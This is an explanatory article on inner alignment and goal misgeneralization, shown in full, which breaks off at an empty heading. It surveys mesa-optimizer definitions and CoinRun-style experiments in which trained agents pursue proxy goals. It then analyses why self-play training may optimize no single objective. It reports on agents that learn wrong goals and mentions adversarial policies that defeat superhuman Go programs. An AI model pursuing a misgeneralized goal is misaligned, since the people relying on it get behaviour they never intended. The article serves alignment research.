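# Inner alignment when training has no fixed base objective: self-play and adversarial training

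## What do inner alignment and goal misgeneralization mean when the objective is fixed?

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its training rewarded. A system can score well in training but learn a different goal that happened to earn the same score, and the difference may only show in new situations. The standard definitions assume that the objective stays fixed throughout training. Self-play doesn't obviously fit this assumption, because a program that learns a game by playing copies of itself faces an opponent that keeps changing, and what counts as good play changes too. This section covers the simpler case, where the objective is fixed.

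### Training on one objective

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment step by step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Programmers usually write the reward function R(s, a, s′) in advance. It gives the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. In a maze, the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise.

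In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Training looks for parameters with a high expected return, which is the average total reward over an episode:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The usual method is gradient descent (strictly ascent, when the aim is to raise a score rather than lower a loss). The algorithm estimates the direction in which a small change to θ would raise J fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many times. Programmers write the reward but not the behavior, which results from this process.

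### The 2019 framework

Training might produce a model with a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how the system works internally, so good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

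Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through parameters. The network it trains may also be an optimizer. If so, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word used as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems", which in RL is generally the expected return, J. The mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own possible outputs. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the search found that did well in training.

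A system also has a behavioral objective, the one it appears to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from observed behavior, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines the behavioral objective as what a perfect version of these methods would recover. By this definition everything has a behavioral objective, even the bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. The concept is therefore informative only when the system really is optimizing for something.

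Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and the intended goal, meaning what the designers want. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. A perfect reward function solves outer alignment, but the mesa-objective can still differ from the base objective.

Their illustration is a maze. Suppose that an agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, under this base objective:

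O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise

A second function gives exactly the same scores in every one of those mazes:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for the blue door, in which case its objective is robustly aligned. It may instead competently navigate to the red objects, or fail to navigate competently at all. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the red-object case pseudo-alignment, meaning that the agent's objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not elsewhere. More training in the original mazes can't be relied on to help, because rewarding the agent for reaching doors and rewarding it for reaching red objects produce identical rewards there.

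"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is theoretical, apart from a loose analogy with natural selection. It states that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

### The 2020 definitions

People soon began to use "inner alignment" for any failure in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation and its goal doesn't, whether or not the system runs an internal search. In 2020 Hubinger published a stricter set of definitions to clear this up. They rest on one informal notion. An agent counts as impact aligned with humans when it avoids actions "that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". The others build on it:

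| Term | What has the property | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | an agent | "the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans" |
| Capability robustness | an agent | it "performs well on its behavioral objective even in deployment/off-distribution" |
| Outer alignment | an objective function r | "all models that perform optimally on r", given perfect training and unlimited data, are intent aligned |
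| Objective robustness | an agent | the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned with its base objective |
| Inner alignment | a mesa-optimizer | "the optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective" of its training |

The phrase "optimal policy" refers to what the agent would do if it pursued its objective flawlessly, so mistakes in pursuing that objective don't count as evidence of a bad goal.

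By these definitions, inner alignment gives objective robustness. Objective robustness and outer alignment together give intent alignment, and intent alignment with capability robustness gives an agent that doesn't do bad things. So a system can be both inner and outer aligned and still cause harm through incompetence. A system that runs no search can also have objective robustness, even though inner alignment doesn't apply to it.

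### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

The experiments came a little later and mostly dropped the assumption about internal search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presents what it describes as the first empirical demonstrations of an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new environment "yet pursues the wrong goal". The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and became good at the game.

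Then the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, handling obstacles as well as before. It seemed to have learned to move right, although the reward was for getting the coin. In training, moving right had also gotten it the coin.

"Move right" is a guess about what the agent learned, and "go to the wall" would fit the same runs. To test which was right, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But agents of this kind also have a critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Two parts of one agent, trained on the same reward function, had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.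 This is a reason to be a bit wary of talking about *the* goal a system has learned, even in the simplest setting.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels "greatly improved" goal generalization, and more randomization helped further. In a replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reduced the failure further by placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agent could then cope with coins anywhere in the level. They also tested the original agent on levels with an invisible coin. It earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one, so it probably picked up coins only by bumping into them on its way right.

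Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. They trained one agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it for opening chests, which takes keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. It's not obvious that this was a mistake, because whether the goal was the color or the shape depended on the reward function the experimenters had in mind, and nothing in training distinguished the two.

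### Two definitions of the failure

Both groups tried to say precisely what had gone wrong. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function. On the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the candidates:

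p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The terms η are prior weights on the possible reward functions R and devices d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment under the original reward function and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The second condition means that a goal explains the policy's behavior better than a rule does.

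They checked this on a small grid where they could compute everything. The probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorized path. The test correctly separates the two failures. The computation, they admit, quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to RL. In their account, training selects a function f_θ using a scoring function s(f_θ, D_train), which measures performance on the training data. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior fits some other goal instead. Provisionally, a model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. This capability requirement, which Langosco and colleagues'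 definition lacks, excludes models that couldn't have pursued the intended goal anyway and so haven't misdirected any ability.

The definition doesn't require the network to perform search or represent a goal, so it also covers language models. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher was given ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated a question about the value of 6.

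Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flawed score. They associate specification gaming with outer misalignment and goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment, and treat a misaligned mesa-optimizer as one kind of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues instead regard mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as distinct, because a mesa-optimizer might have the right objective and pursue it by unacceptable means. They also say that their results don't show whether the agents search internally. This seems right, since an agent that runs past a coin could be planning or following a habit.

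### How the terms are used now

The looser sense is now the usual one. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes inner alignment as "the problem of ensuring models don't generalize in misaligned ways", which doesn't mention mesa-optimizers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", and still uses CoinRun as its example. Some sources keep the older distinction. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for instance, treats a learned optimizer with a divergent objective as a separate problem from a goal that generalizes badly.

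More recent experiments train agents in several stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, most on one target first and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favor in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly coherent. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. The objective changed once, on a schedule the experimenters set, and stayed fixed within each stage.

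People disagree about how much any of this should worry us. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example is nearly as severe as arguments for catastrophe require, and that many depend on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore chests. The criticism of the examples is fair, and Shah and colleagues concede that they built many of theirs to show the failure. The point about language models is weaker, because a model that can explain the right goal may still not act on it.

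### Adding an opponent

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Adversarial training is a broader term for training a system against opponents, or on inputs or tasks, chosen to make it fail. Both are easiest to describe as games.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player's payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. Paper is still best against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, because it averages ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round, while rock averages 0 and scissors −¼.

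A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. Every policy averages exactly 0 against an opponent who plays this way, so neither player gains or loses by switching while the other doesn't.

None of the definitions above has an obvious place for an opponent that learns. The 2019 and 2020 definitions of inner alignment both compare the mesa-objective with a single base objective. Outer alignment is a property of one function r. Langosco and colleagues use the reward function R from training to judge whether test reward is "low", and they note that multi-agent systems "do not naturally fit into the framework". Shah and colleagues derive the intended goal from a single scoring function s.

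The definition can still apply when the training data changes. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learns continuously while it chops down trees, until hardly any are left. The definition applies despite this change in the agent's surroundings because the reward for chopping stays the same throughout.

The definitions also apply when the opponent is fixed. Suppose an agent trains against an opponent that always plays rock, and u(π, π′) is the payoff of policy π against policy π′. Then u(π, rock) depends only on the agent's policy and can serve as the base objective. The agent learns to play paper. Training can't distinguish "beat the opponent" from "show paper", just as it couldn't distinguish doors from red things, but a test against scissors will reveal which one the agent learned. If the opponent is also learning, however, it will switch to scissors during training. The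 agent's score is then u(π, scissors), a different function that is maximized by playing rock, and it is no longer clear which function should replace R, r or s in the definitions.

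## Why can self-play training have no single function that it optimizes?

When two players learn at the same time, their combined changes may or may not optimize some function. For a given game, this is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

### A test for a single objective

With a single loss ℓ to lower, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters w like this:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

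Here the gradient ∇ℓ lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and η is the step size. When several networks learn together, each has its own parameters and its own loss. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, put the players' gradients into one list, the simultaneous gradient:

ξ(w) = (∇₁ℓ₁, ∇₂ℓ₂, …, ∇ₙℓₙ)

The symbol ∇ᵢ means the gradient with respect to player i's own parameters only. Player i's loss usually depends on the other players' parameters too, but player i can't change those. Joint training then uses the update w ← w − ηξ(w). This is gradient descent on a single function only if ξ is the gradient of some function P of all the parameters.

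To test whether ξ is the gradient of some function P, check whether its matrix of derivatives J, with entries J_ab = ∂ξ_a/∂w_b, is symmetric. If ξ is the gradient of P, each entry of J is a second derivative of P. The order of differentiation does not matter, so J_ab = J_ba. The converse also holds if the parameters can take any real values. If J is symmetric everywhere, integrating ξ along a path from a fixed starting point gives a total that depends only on where the path ends, and that total is P.

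Consider a game in which player 1 controls one parameter, x, and player 2 controls one parameter, y. A single objective exists only if, for all values of x and y, the slope of player 1's objective with respect to x changes with y at the same rate as the slope of player 2's objective with respect to y changes with x.

### Two games with the same equilibrium

Suppose player 1 controls x and has loss xy, while player 2 controls y and has loss −xy. The simultaneous gradient is ξ = (y, −x). Increasing y by 1 raises the first component by 1, but increasing x by 1 lowers the second by 1. The Jacobian J of ξ is therefore not symmetric, so no function P has ξ as its gradient.

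With a step size of 0.1, each update is

x ← x − 0.1y,  y ← y + 0.1x

The point (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continues around the equilibrium at (0, 0). The squares of the new coordinates add up to 1.01(x² + y²), so the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% each step. A full lap takes about 63 steps and ends roughly 37% farther out. Smaller steps reduce the outward drift, and as the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a circle.

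The circle also shows directly why there can't be a P. If the players were following gradient descent on P with very small steps, P would keep falling until they reached a flat place. But after one lap they are back where they began, so P would have to be lower than it was at the start, even though the point is the same.

If both players instead have the loss xy, the simultaneous gradient is (y, x), the two influences are both +1, and P = xy. Starting from (1, 0), training moves to (1, −0.1) and then to (1.01, −0.2), while P goes from 0 to −0.1 to about −0.2 and continues to fall without limit. This game also has an equilibrium at (0, 0), since neither player can gain by moving away from it alone, but training moves further from it. So training with a single objective isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

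Conflict alone doesn't rule out a single objective. Suppose player 1 controls x and has loss x² + y², while player 2 controls y and has loss −(x² + y²). The game is zero-sum, yet training is gradient descent on x² − y². Neither player's slope depends on what the other does, and a two-player zero-sum game can pass the test only when this is true. Since one loss is the negative of the other, the players' effects on each other's slopes are always exact opposites, so they can be equal only if both are zero. The loss then splits into one part that depends only on player 1 and another that depends only on player 2, so neither player has a reason to adapt to the other.

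### Pull and rotation

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose mirror image is its negative:

J = S + A,  S = ½(J + Jᵀ),  A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) first used this split to classify games, and Letcher and colleagues developed it. A game is a potential game if A is zero everywhere, which makes training descent on one function, and a Hamiltonian game if S is zero everywhere. The term "Hamiltonian" comes from the physics of systems that conserve energy, such as a planet in orbit.

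Hamiltonian games also conserve a quantity, H = ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. The gradient of H is Jᵀξ, which equals Aᵀξ in a Hamiltonian game. Because A is antisymmetric, Aᵀξ is perpendicular to ξ, so training moves at right angles to the gradient of H and H stays constant. In the game with losses xy and −xy, H is ½(x² + y²), so the path is a circle.

Training leaves H unchanged, so H is not a hidden objective that training minimizes. Gradient descent on H would reach the equilibrium, but that would be a different training algorithm. Letcher and colleagues propose a correction based on this idea, which adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to the usual update and makes the players spiral inward.

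In some games, training spirals in to the equilibrium without help. If we add ¼x² to player 1's loss and ¼y² to player 2's, both diagonal entries of the matrix J become ½. The off-diagonal entries are still +1 and −1, so J fails the test as before, and training isn't descending any function in the strict sense. But with a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks by almost 9% a step, so training reliably converges there.

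The split into S and A applies to the matrix J at each point, and doesn't separate the game into two games. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* that one generally can't find a potential game and a Hamiltonian game whose simultaneous gradients add up to the original. Pure Hamiltonian games are a very narrow class, because an antisymmetric J everywhere forces ξ to be a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, and neural networks are far from linear. Zhou and colleagues offer two exact decompositions. Each has a component that neither gathers nearby starting points together nor spreads them apart. Gradient training under that component may keep returning to where it started or may drift off to infinity. It's safer to read S and A as local tendencies, a pull and a rotation, than as two games the players are playing at once.

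### One network playing itself

So far each player has had its own parameters, but in the simplest self-play one network plays both sides. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this with a payoff φ(v, w), which measures how well an agent with parameters v does against an agent with parameters w. For example, the payoff could be the first agent's probability of winning minus ½. Swapping the players flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

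A network's score against itself, φ(v, v), cannot serve as the objective because it is 0 for every network, however good or bad, so its gradient is always zero. Training can also produce a zero gradient by accident. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that one common training method gives exactly zero policy gradient if it scores a single output in both roles of a zero-sum game and normalizes the scores together.

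Self-play therefore holds the opponent still while it works out each update. The self-play gradient is

g(v) = ∇ᵥφ(v, w), evaluated at w = v

Each opponent w defines a separate objective, φ(·, w), which scores every possible agent. Self-play improves the agent a little on the objective defined by its current self, then replaces that objective with the one defined by the improved agent. Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as an algorithm that "poses and masters a sequence of objectives". The agent's own learning, rather than the experimenter, determines which objective comes next.

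The symmetry test also applies here. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, write the derivative matrix of g as the sum of two blocks. The first describes how the agent's slope changes with its own parameters and is symmetric. The second describes how that slope changes with the opponent's parameters and is antisymmetric, because φ changes sign when the players swap. So self-play follows the gradient of a single function exactly when the second block is zero at every v.

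That happens in a transitive game, where one rating per agent settles everything:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The gradient of this payoff with respect to v is ∇f(v) for every opponent, so self-play is gradient ascent on f. Different opponents give objectives that differ only by a constant, so these objectives all have the same maximum. Training therefore optimizes a fixed function, f, even if no programmer wrote it down.

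In the Elo system used for chess ratings, the probability that v beats w is an S-shaped function of f(v) − f(w). The best direction for improvement is still ∇f(v), but the strength of the training signal depends on the rating gap. Against an opponent that the agent already beats 99% of the time, the signal is about 25 times weaker than against an equal. Self-play is useful in such games because it always supplies an opponent of the right level.

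Cyclic games are the other extreme. In these games, every agent's average payoff against all agents is zero, because wins against some opponents exactly balance losses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, f(v) is v's average payoff against all agents.

For example, suppose the players are rock, paper, scissors and a beginner who loses to all three. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and a player's rating is its average score against all four players, including itself. Rock, paper and scissors each have a rating of ¼, and the beginner has −¾. The differences in rating account for every win over the beginner, but not for the wins among rock, paper and scissors, which have equal ratings and beat each other in a cycle. Self-play that starts from the beginner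 therefore improves once and then cycles through the other three.

We can't conclude that f is the base objective and ignore the cyclic part, because the averages depend on how often each opponent appears. If rock is twice as common as each of the others, paper's rating rises to 0.4, rock's falls to 0.2 and scissors' falls to 0, which makes paper the best agent. The theorem takes a distribution over opponents as given, and self-play doesn't specify one. In a purely transitive game any distribution gives the same ranking, but in a mixed game the ranking can depend on the distribution, so someone has to choose one.

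### The disc game

The simplest cyclic game for a learning agent is the disc game from the same paper. An agent is a point in a disc, with two parameters, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

An agent beats every opponent less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise. If three agents are a third of a turn apart, each beats one of the other two and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent at the center draws with everyone.

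The self-play gradient g(v) = (v₂, −v₁) is always at right angles to v, so self-play moves the agent clockwise around the disc. With a step size of 0.1, an agent at (1, 0) moves to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2), the mirror image of the path in the game with losses xy and −xy. Each new agent beats the one before it by a payoff of about 0.1. But after 32 steps, if the disc is large enough to hold the path, the agent has gone just past half a turn and loses to the agent at (1, 0).

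This would be hard to notice during training. Among the starting agent and the first 31 updates, every later agent beats every earlier one, so anyone who rated these checkpoints against each other would report steady progress. Cebra and Strang show that something similar holds generally when the payoff is smooth. Suppose a group of agents is clustered around a point where the self-play gradient isn't zero. Making the group ten times tighter shrinks the typical squared size of the transitive part of its results by a factor of 100, and that of the cyclic part by at least 10,000. The results among similar agents therefore look like a hierarchy, and successive checkpoints are usually similar. But near an interior equilibrium, where the self-play gradient vanishes, cycles can remain even among similar agents.

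*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that essentially any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is a weighted sum of disc games when the agents are described in suitable coordinates. This includes transitive games. If each agent is placed at the point (f, 1), where f is its rating, the disc-game formula gives f(v) − f(w). The agents then lie on a straight line to one side of the center, so improvement has a direction, whereas cycles need agents on all sides of the center.

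### Three claims that need separating

Someone who complains that self-play has no objective might mean that the players have no well-defined loss, that the joint update isn't the gradient of any function, or that no measure of strength improves. These are different claims, and the examples come apart in every way that matters:

| Game and training | Does each player have a loss at each moment? | Is the update the gradient of one function? | Does a measure of strength rise? |
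|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive game, self-play | Yes | Yes, of f | Yes, f |
| Elo-type game, two separate networks | Yes | No | Yes, f for each network |
| Disc game, self-play | Yes | No | No |
| Rim of the disc, with the angle as the only parameter | Yes | Yes, of the angle | No |

Every row in the table has a loss, because once the opponent's parameters are fixed, the payoff is an ordinary function of the agent's own parameters. Vague or undefined rewards are therefore not the reason some rows lack an objective.

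In the Elo row, two networks with separate parameters train against each other. Each one moves in the direction ∇f, so both ratings rise. But how fast the leader learns depends on how far behind the other network is, and the two networks' effects on each other's updates have opposite signs, as they always do in a zero-sum game. The update therefore fails the symmetry test, even though both networks are increasing the same function f.

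The last row shows the reverse. If agents are points on the rim of the disc and the parameter is the angle a, the payoff against an agent at angle b is sin(b − a). The self-play gradient is −1 everywhere, so training lowers the angle forever. This optimizes the function −a, but after a full turn the agent plays exactly as it did at the start. Whether the self-play gradient is the gradient of a function can therefore depend on how the agents are parametrized, which is a reason not to give that test too much weight.

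Letcher and colleagues conflate two of these claims when they write that "since there is no single objective, there is no way to measure progress". They are referring to generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Progress is hard to measure there because neither network's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the images. But the inference doesn't hold in general, because some quantity may still improve even if training doesn't follow the gradient of a single function.

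*Priority Coordination Games* (2026) gives an example, from outside machine learning, of a function that always rises but doesn't measure anything anyone wants. Agents choose priority levels, and each earns more the sooner it gets served. The game isn't an exact potential game, but every move that benefits the agent making it raises the sum of all the levels. With N agents and K levels, the process therefore stops after at most N(K − 1) such moves. The sum only measures how much priority the agents are claiming in total.

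### Cycling in no-regret learning

The rotation also occurs with learning rules other than naive gradient descent. Game theorists have long studied rules with low regret. Regret here is the gap between a player's average payoff and the average payoff the best single strategy would have received against the same opponents. A well-known family of these rules, follow the regularized leader, tracks the total payoff each strategy would have received so far. It then plays the mixture of strategies with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on one strategy.

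Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a continuous-time version of these rules. Each player's regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by time, whatever the opponents do. But when two such learners play a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, such as rock-paper-scissors, they don't settle down. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

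The proof first shows that the learning process preserves volume if one tracks the differences between the running totals, so a cloud of starting points may stretch and bend but can't shrink to a point. The cloud can't escape to infinity either, because a measure of how far the players are from equilibrium stays constant. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded process that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started.

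The players' average behavior over time converges to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner's long-run average approaches playing each move a third of the time, but its policy at each step doesn't converge. So a low-regret guarantee applies to training overall and doesn't carry over to the final network.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if no equilibrium of a zero-sum game uses every strategy, the players first stop using the strategies that appear in no equilibrium and then cycle among the rest. Learning settles on a single point only if the game has just one equilibrium and each player uses a single strategy in it.

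Real training takes finite, noisy steps. Finite steps can push the players outward, as in the 1% growth above, and so can noise. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) finds that in harmonic games, a broad class that includes zero-sum games like rock-paper-scissors, even the smallest amount of noise makes the conserved quantity grow on average. The players therefore drift toward the boundary, where they stop using some of their strategies almost entirely. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) studies gradient descent with large steps in generalized rock-paper-scissors, with both players sharing one strategy, as in self-play. The shared strategy stays on one move for a while, then switches to the move that beats it, going through all the moves in a fixed order.

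Outside zero-sum games, even the averages can fail to converge. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game with three strategies per player in which fictitious play, where each player best responds to the others' past behavior, spirals away from the only equilibrium and into a cycle of six outcomes. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient test for which cycles of this kind survive small disturbances. A cycle is stable under best-response learning exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies grow in proportion to their success. So a cycle's stability seems to come from the game rather than from one particular algorithm. The paper also cites earlier work on a related game in which the players earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium. Cycling is therefore not always a failure,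 though in a zero-sum game the players can't both gain from it.

### How cyclic are real games?

Chess and Go are not transitive, at least if one counts every possible strategy. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, each strategy uses its first stones, on its own half of the board, to encode an identification number. It then reads the opponent's number, looks up the pair in a table, and plays to win or lose as the table specifies. Because the table can be filled in any way, this method can produce any pattern of wins and losses. Nobody would play like this, so the theorem shows that cycles exist but provides very little evidence about whether they will arise in training.

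The same work's experiments are more informative. For each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, the researchers built about 1,000 agents by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead and which random seed it used. Some of the agents were trying to lose. The researchers then found the mixture of agents that forms an equilibrium, set those agents aside as the top cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster contains many agents of similar strength that beat each other in cycles. Clusters were small among the best and worst agents and large in between, so plotting cluster size against strength gives the shape of a spinning top.

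They also found this shape in data from 900 agents of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II. All the agents came from one training run in which new agents learned to beat old ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may reflect that training more than StarCraft itself. *JiangJun* (2023) provides better evidence that the pattern isn't an artifact of artificial agents, since it finds a similar spinning-top shape in records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, online.

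Czarnecki and colleagues tested how this affects learning by starting with a small population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles in all of the real games, but above a critical size, nearly all runs reached the best strategies. In the disc game no population was large enough, and in a purely Elo-type game a population of one was enough. The experiment was deliberately pessimistic because it always chose the weakest qualifying agent as the replacement. Actual self-play may find stronger improvements and skip some cycles, so the experiment probably overstates how often a single agent would get stuck.

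In games designed to be cyclic, self-play does badly with ordinary learning algorithms as well. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations from three rival methods. But when they evaluated together all the agents that self-play had produced during training, the group slightly outperformed two of the three. Self-play seems to have found useful strategies that the final agent no longer used.

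The spinning top suggests that cycles matter less as agents get stronger, which may be roughly right for the agents that people and search programs produce. But a cycle can still include a superhuman player. Cebra and Strang point to work on adversarial policies, which are agents trained to beat one specific opponent. In Go, some of these agents beat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs, whom the superhuman programs beat easily. This cycle was discovered only when someone looked for an agent that could beat the superhuman programs.

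## Where do the standard definitions of inner alignment fail in self-play?

Hubinger and colleagues write that the base objective in reinforcement learning is "generally the expected return". In a maze, each policy has a definite expected return, but in a game the return also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is the agent itself, the obvious choice in self-play, the definition of inner alignment becomes empty.

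### Expected return against a copy

In a symmetric zero-sum game, swapping the players flips the sign of φ(v, w), agent v's average payoff against agent w. So φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), which means every agent averages zero against an exact copy of itself, however well it plays.

White moves first in chess, but the game becomes symmetric if each program plays both colors equally often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how one policy can play both sides if the program swaps the two players' parts of the state before the policy chooses player 2's action. Against a copy of itself, a chess program that resigns on its first move loses every game as White and wins every game as Black, so it averages zero, just as the best chess program in the world does against its own copy.

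*Best Response Shaping* (2024) reaches the same result by looking at individual games. Swapping the players' viewpoints turns each possible game into an equally likely one, so both copies have the same expected return. In a zero-sum game, these returns sum to zero, so each is zero.

If the base objective is a policy's expected return against a copy of itself, every policy is optimal. Every mesa-optimizer then counts as inner aligned under the 2020 definition, including one whose mesa-objective is to lose.

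Agents still learn from self-play, because training doesn't use this number. When both copies change together, the payoff changes for two reasons, and their effects cancel:

∇ᵥφ(v, w) + ∇_wφ(v, w) = 0 at w = v

Each self-play update holds the opponent fixed and follows only the effect of changing the program's own strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against this mix, paper averages ¼ and rock averages 0, so a program that moves 10 percentage points from rock to paper averages 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 per game against its old self. When the new version also replaces the opponent, the average returns to zero.

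In practice the algorithm learns from single games, making the winning copy's moves more likely and the losing copy's less likely. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a language model against a copy of itself, first subtracts two quantities from each result: the return expected from that seat and a multiple of the position's estimated value. A win from a bad position therefore counts for more. Neither quantity depends on the chosen move, so subtracting them doesn't bias the gradient.

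Using separate copies of the policy also avoids the exact cancellation that *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* proves for a single output scored in both roles. When that cancellation does occur, training may still change the model, because many training methods penalize drift from an earlier reference model, and this penalty applies even when the game's signal is exactly zero. Training would then optimize only for similarity to the reference model, which is not the objective of the game.

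Outside zero-sum games, the return against a copy does vary between policies, but training can lower it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 3p − p² against a copy, which rises from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. But against a fixed opponent who cooperates with probability q, raising p changes the payoff at a rate of −(1 + q), which is always negative. Self-play therefore trains the policy to defect, which gives the lowest possible return against a copy, so training doesn't select for this function even though it is well defined.

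### A criterion that changes with the opponent

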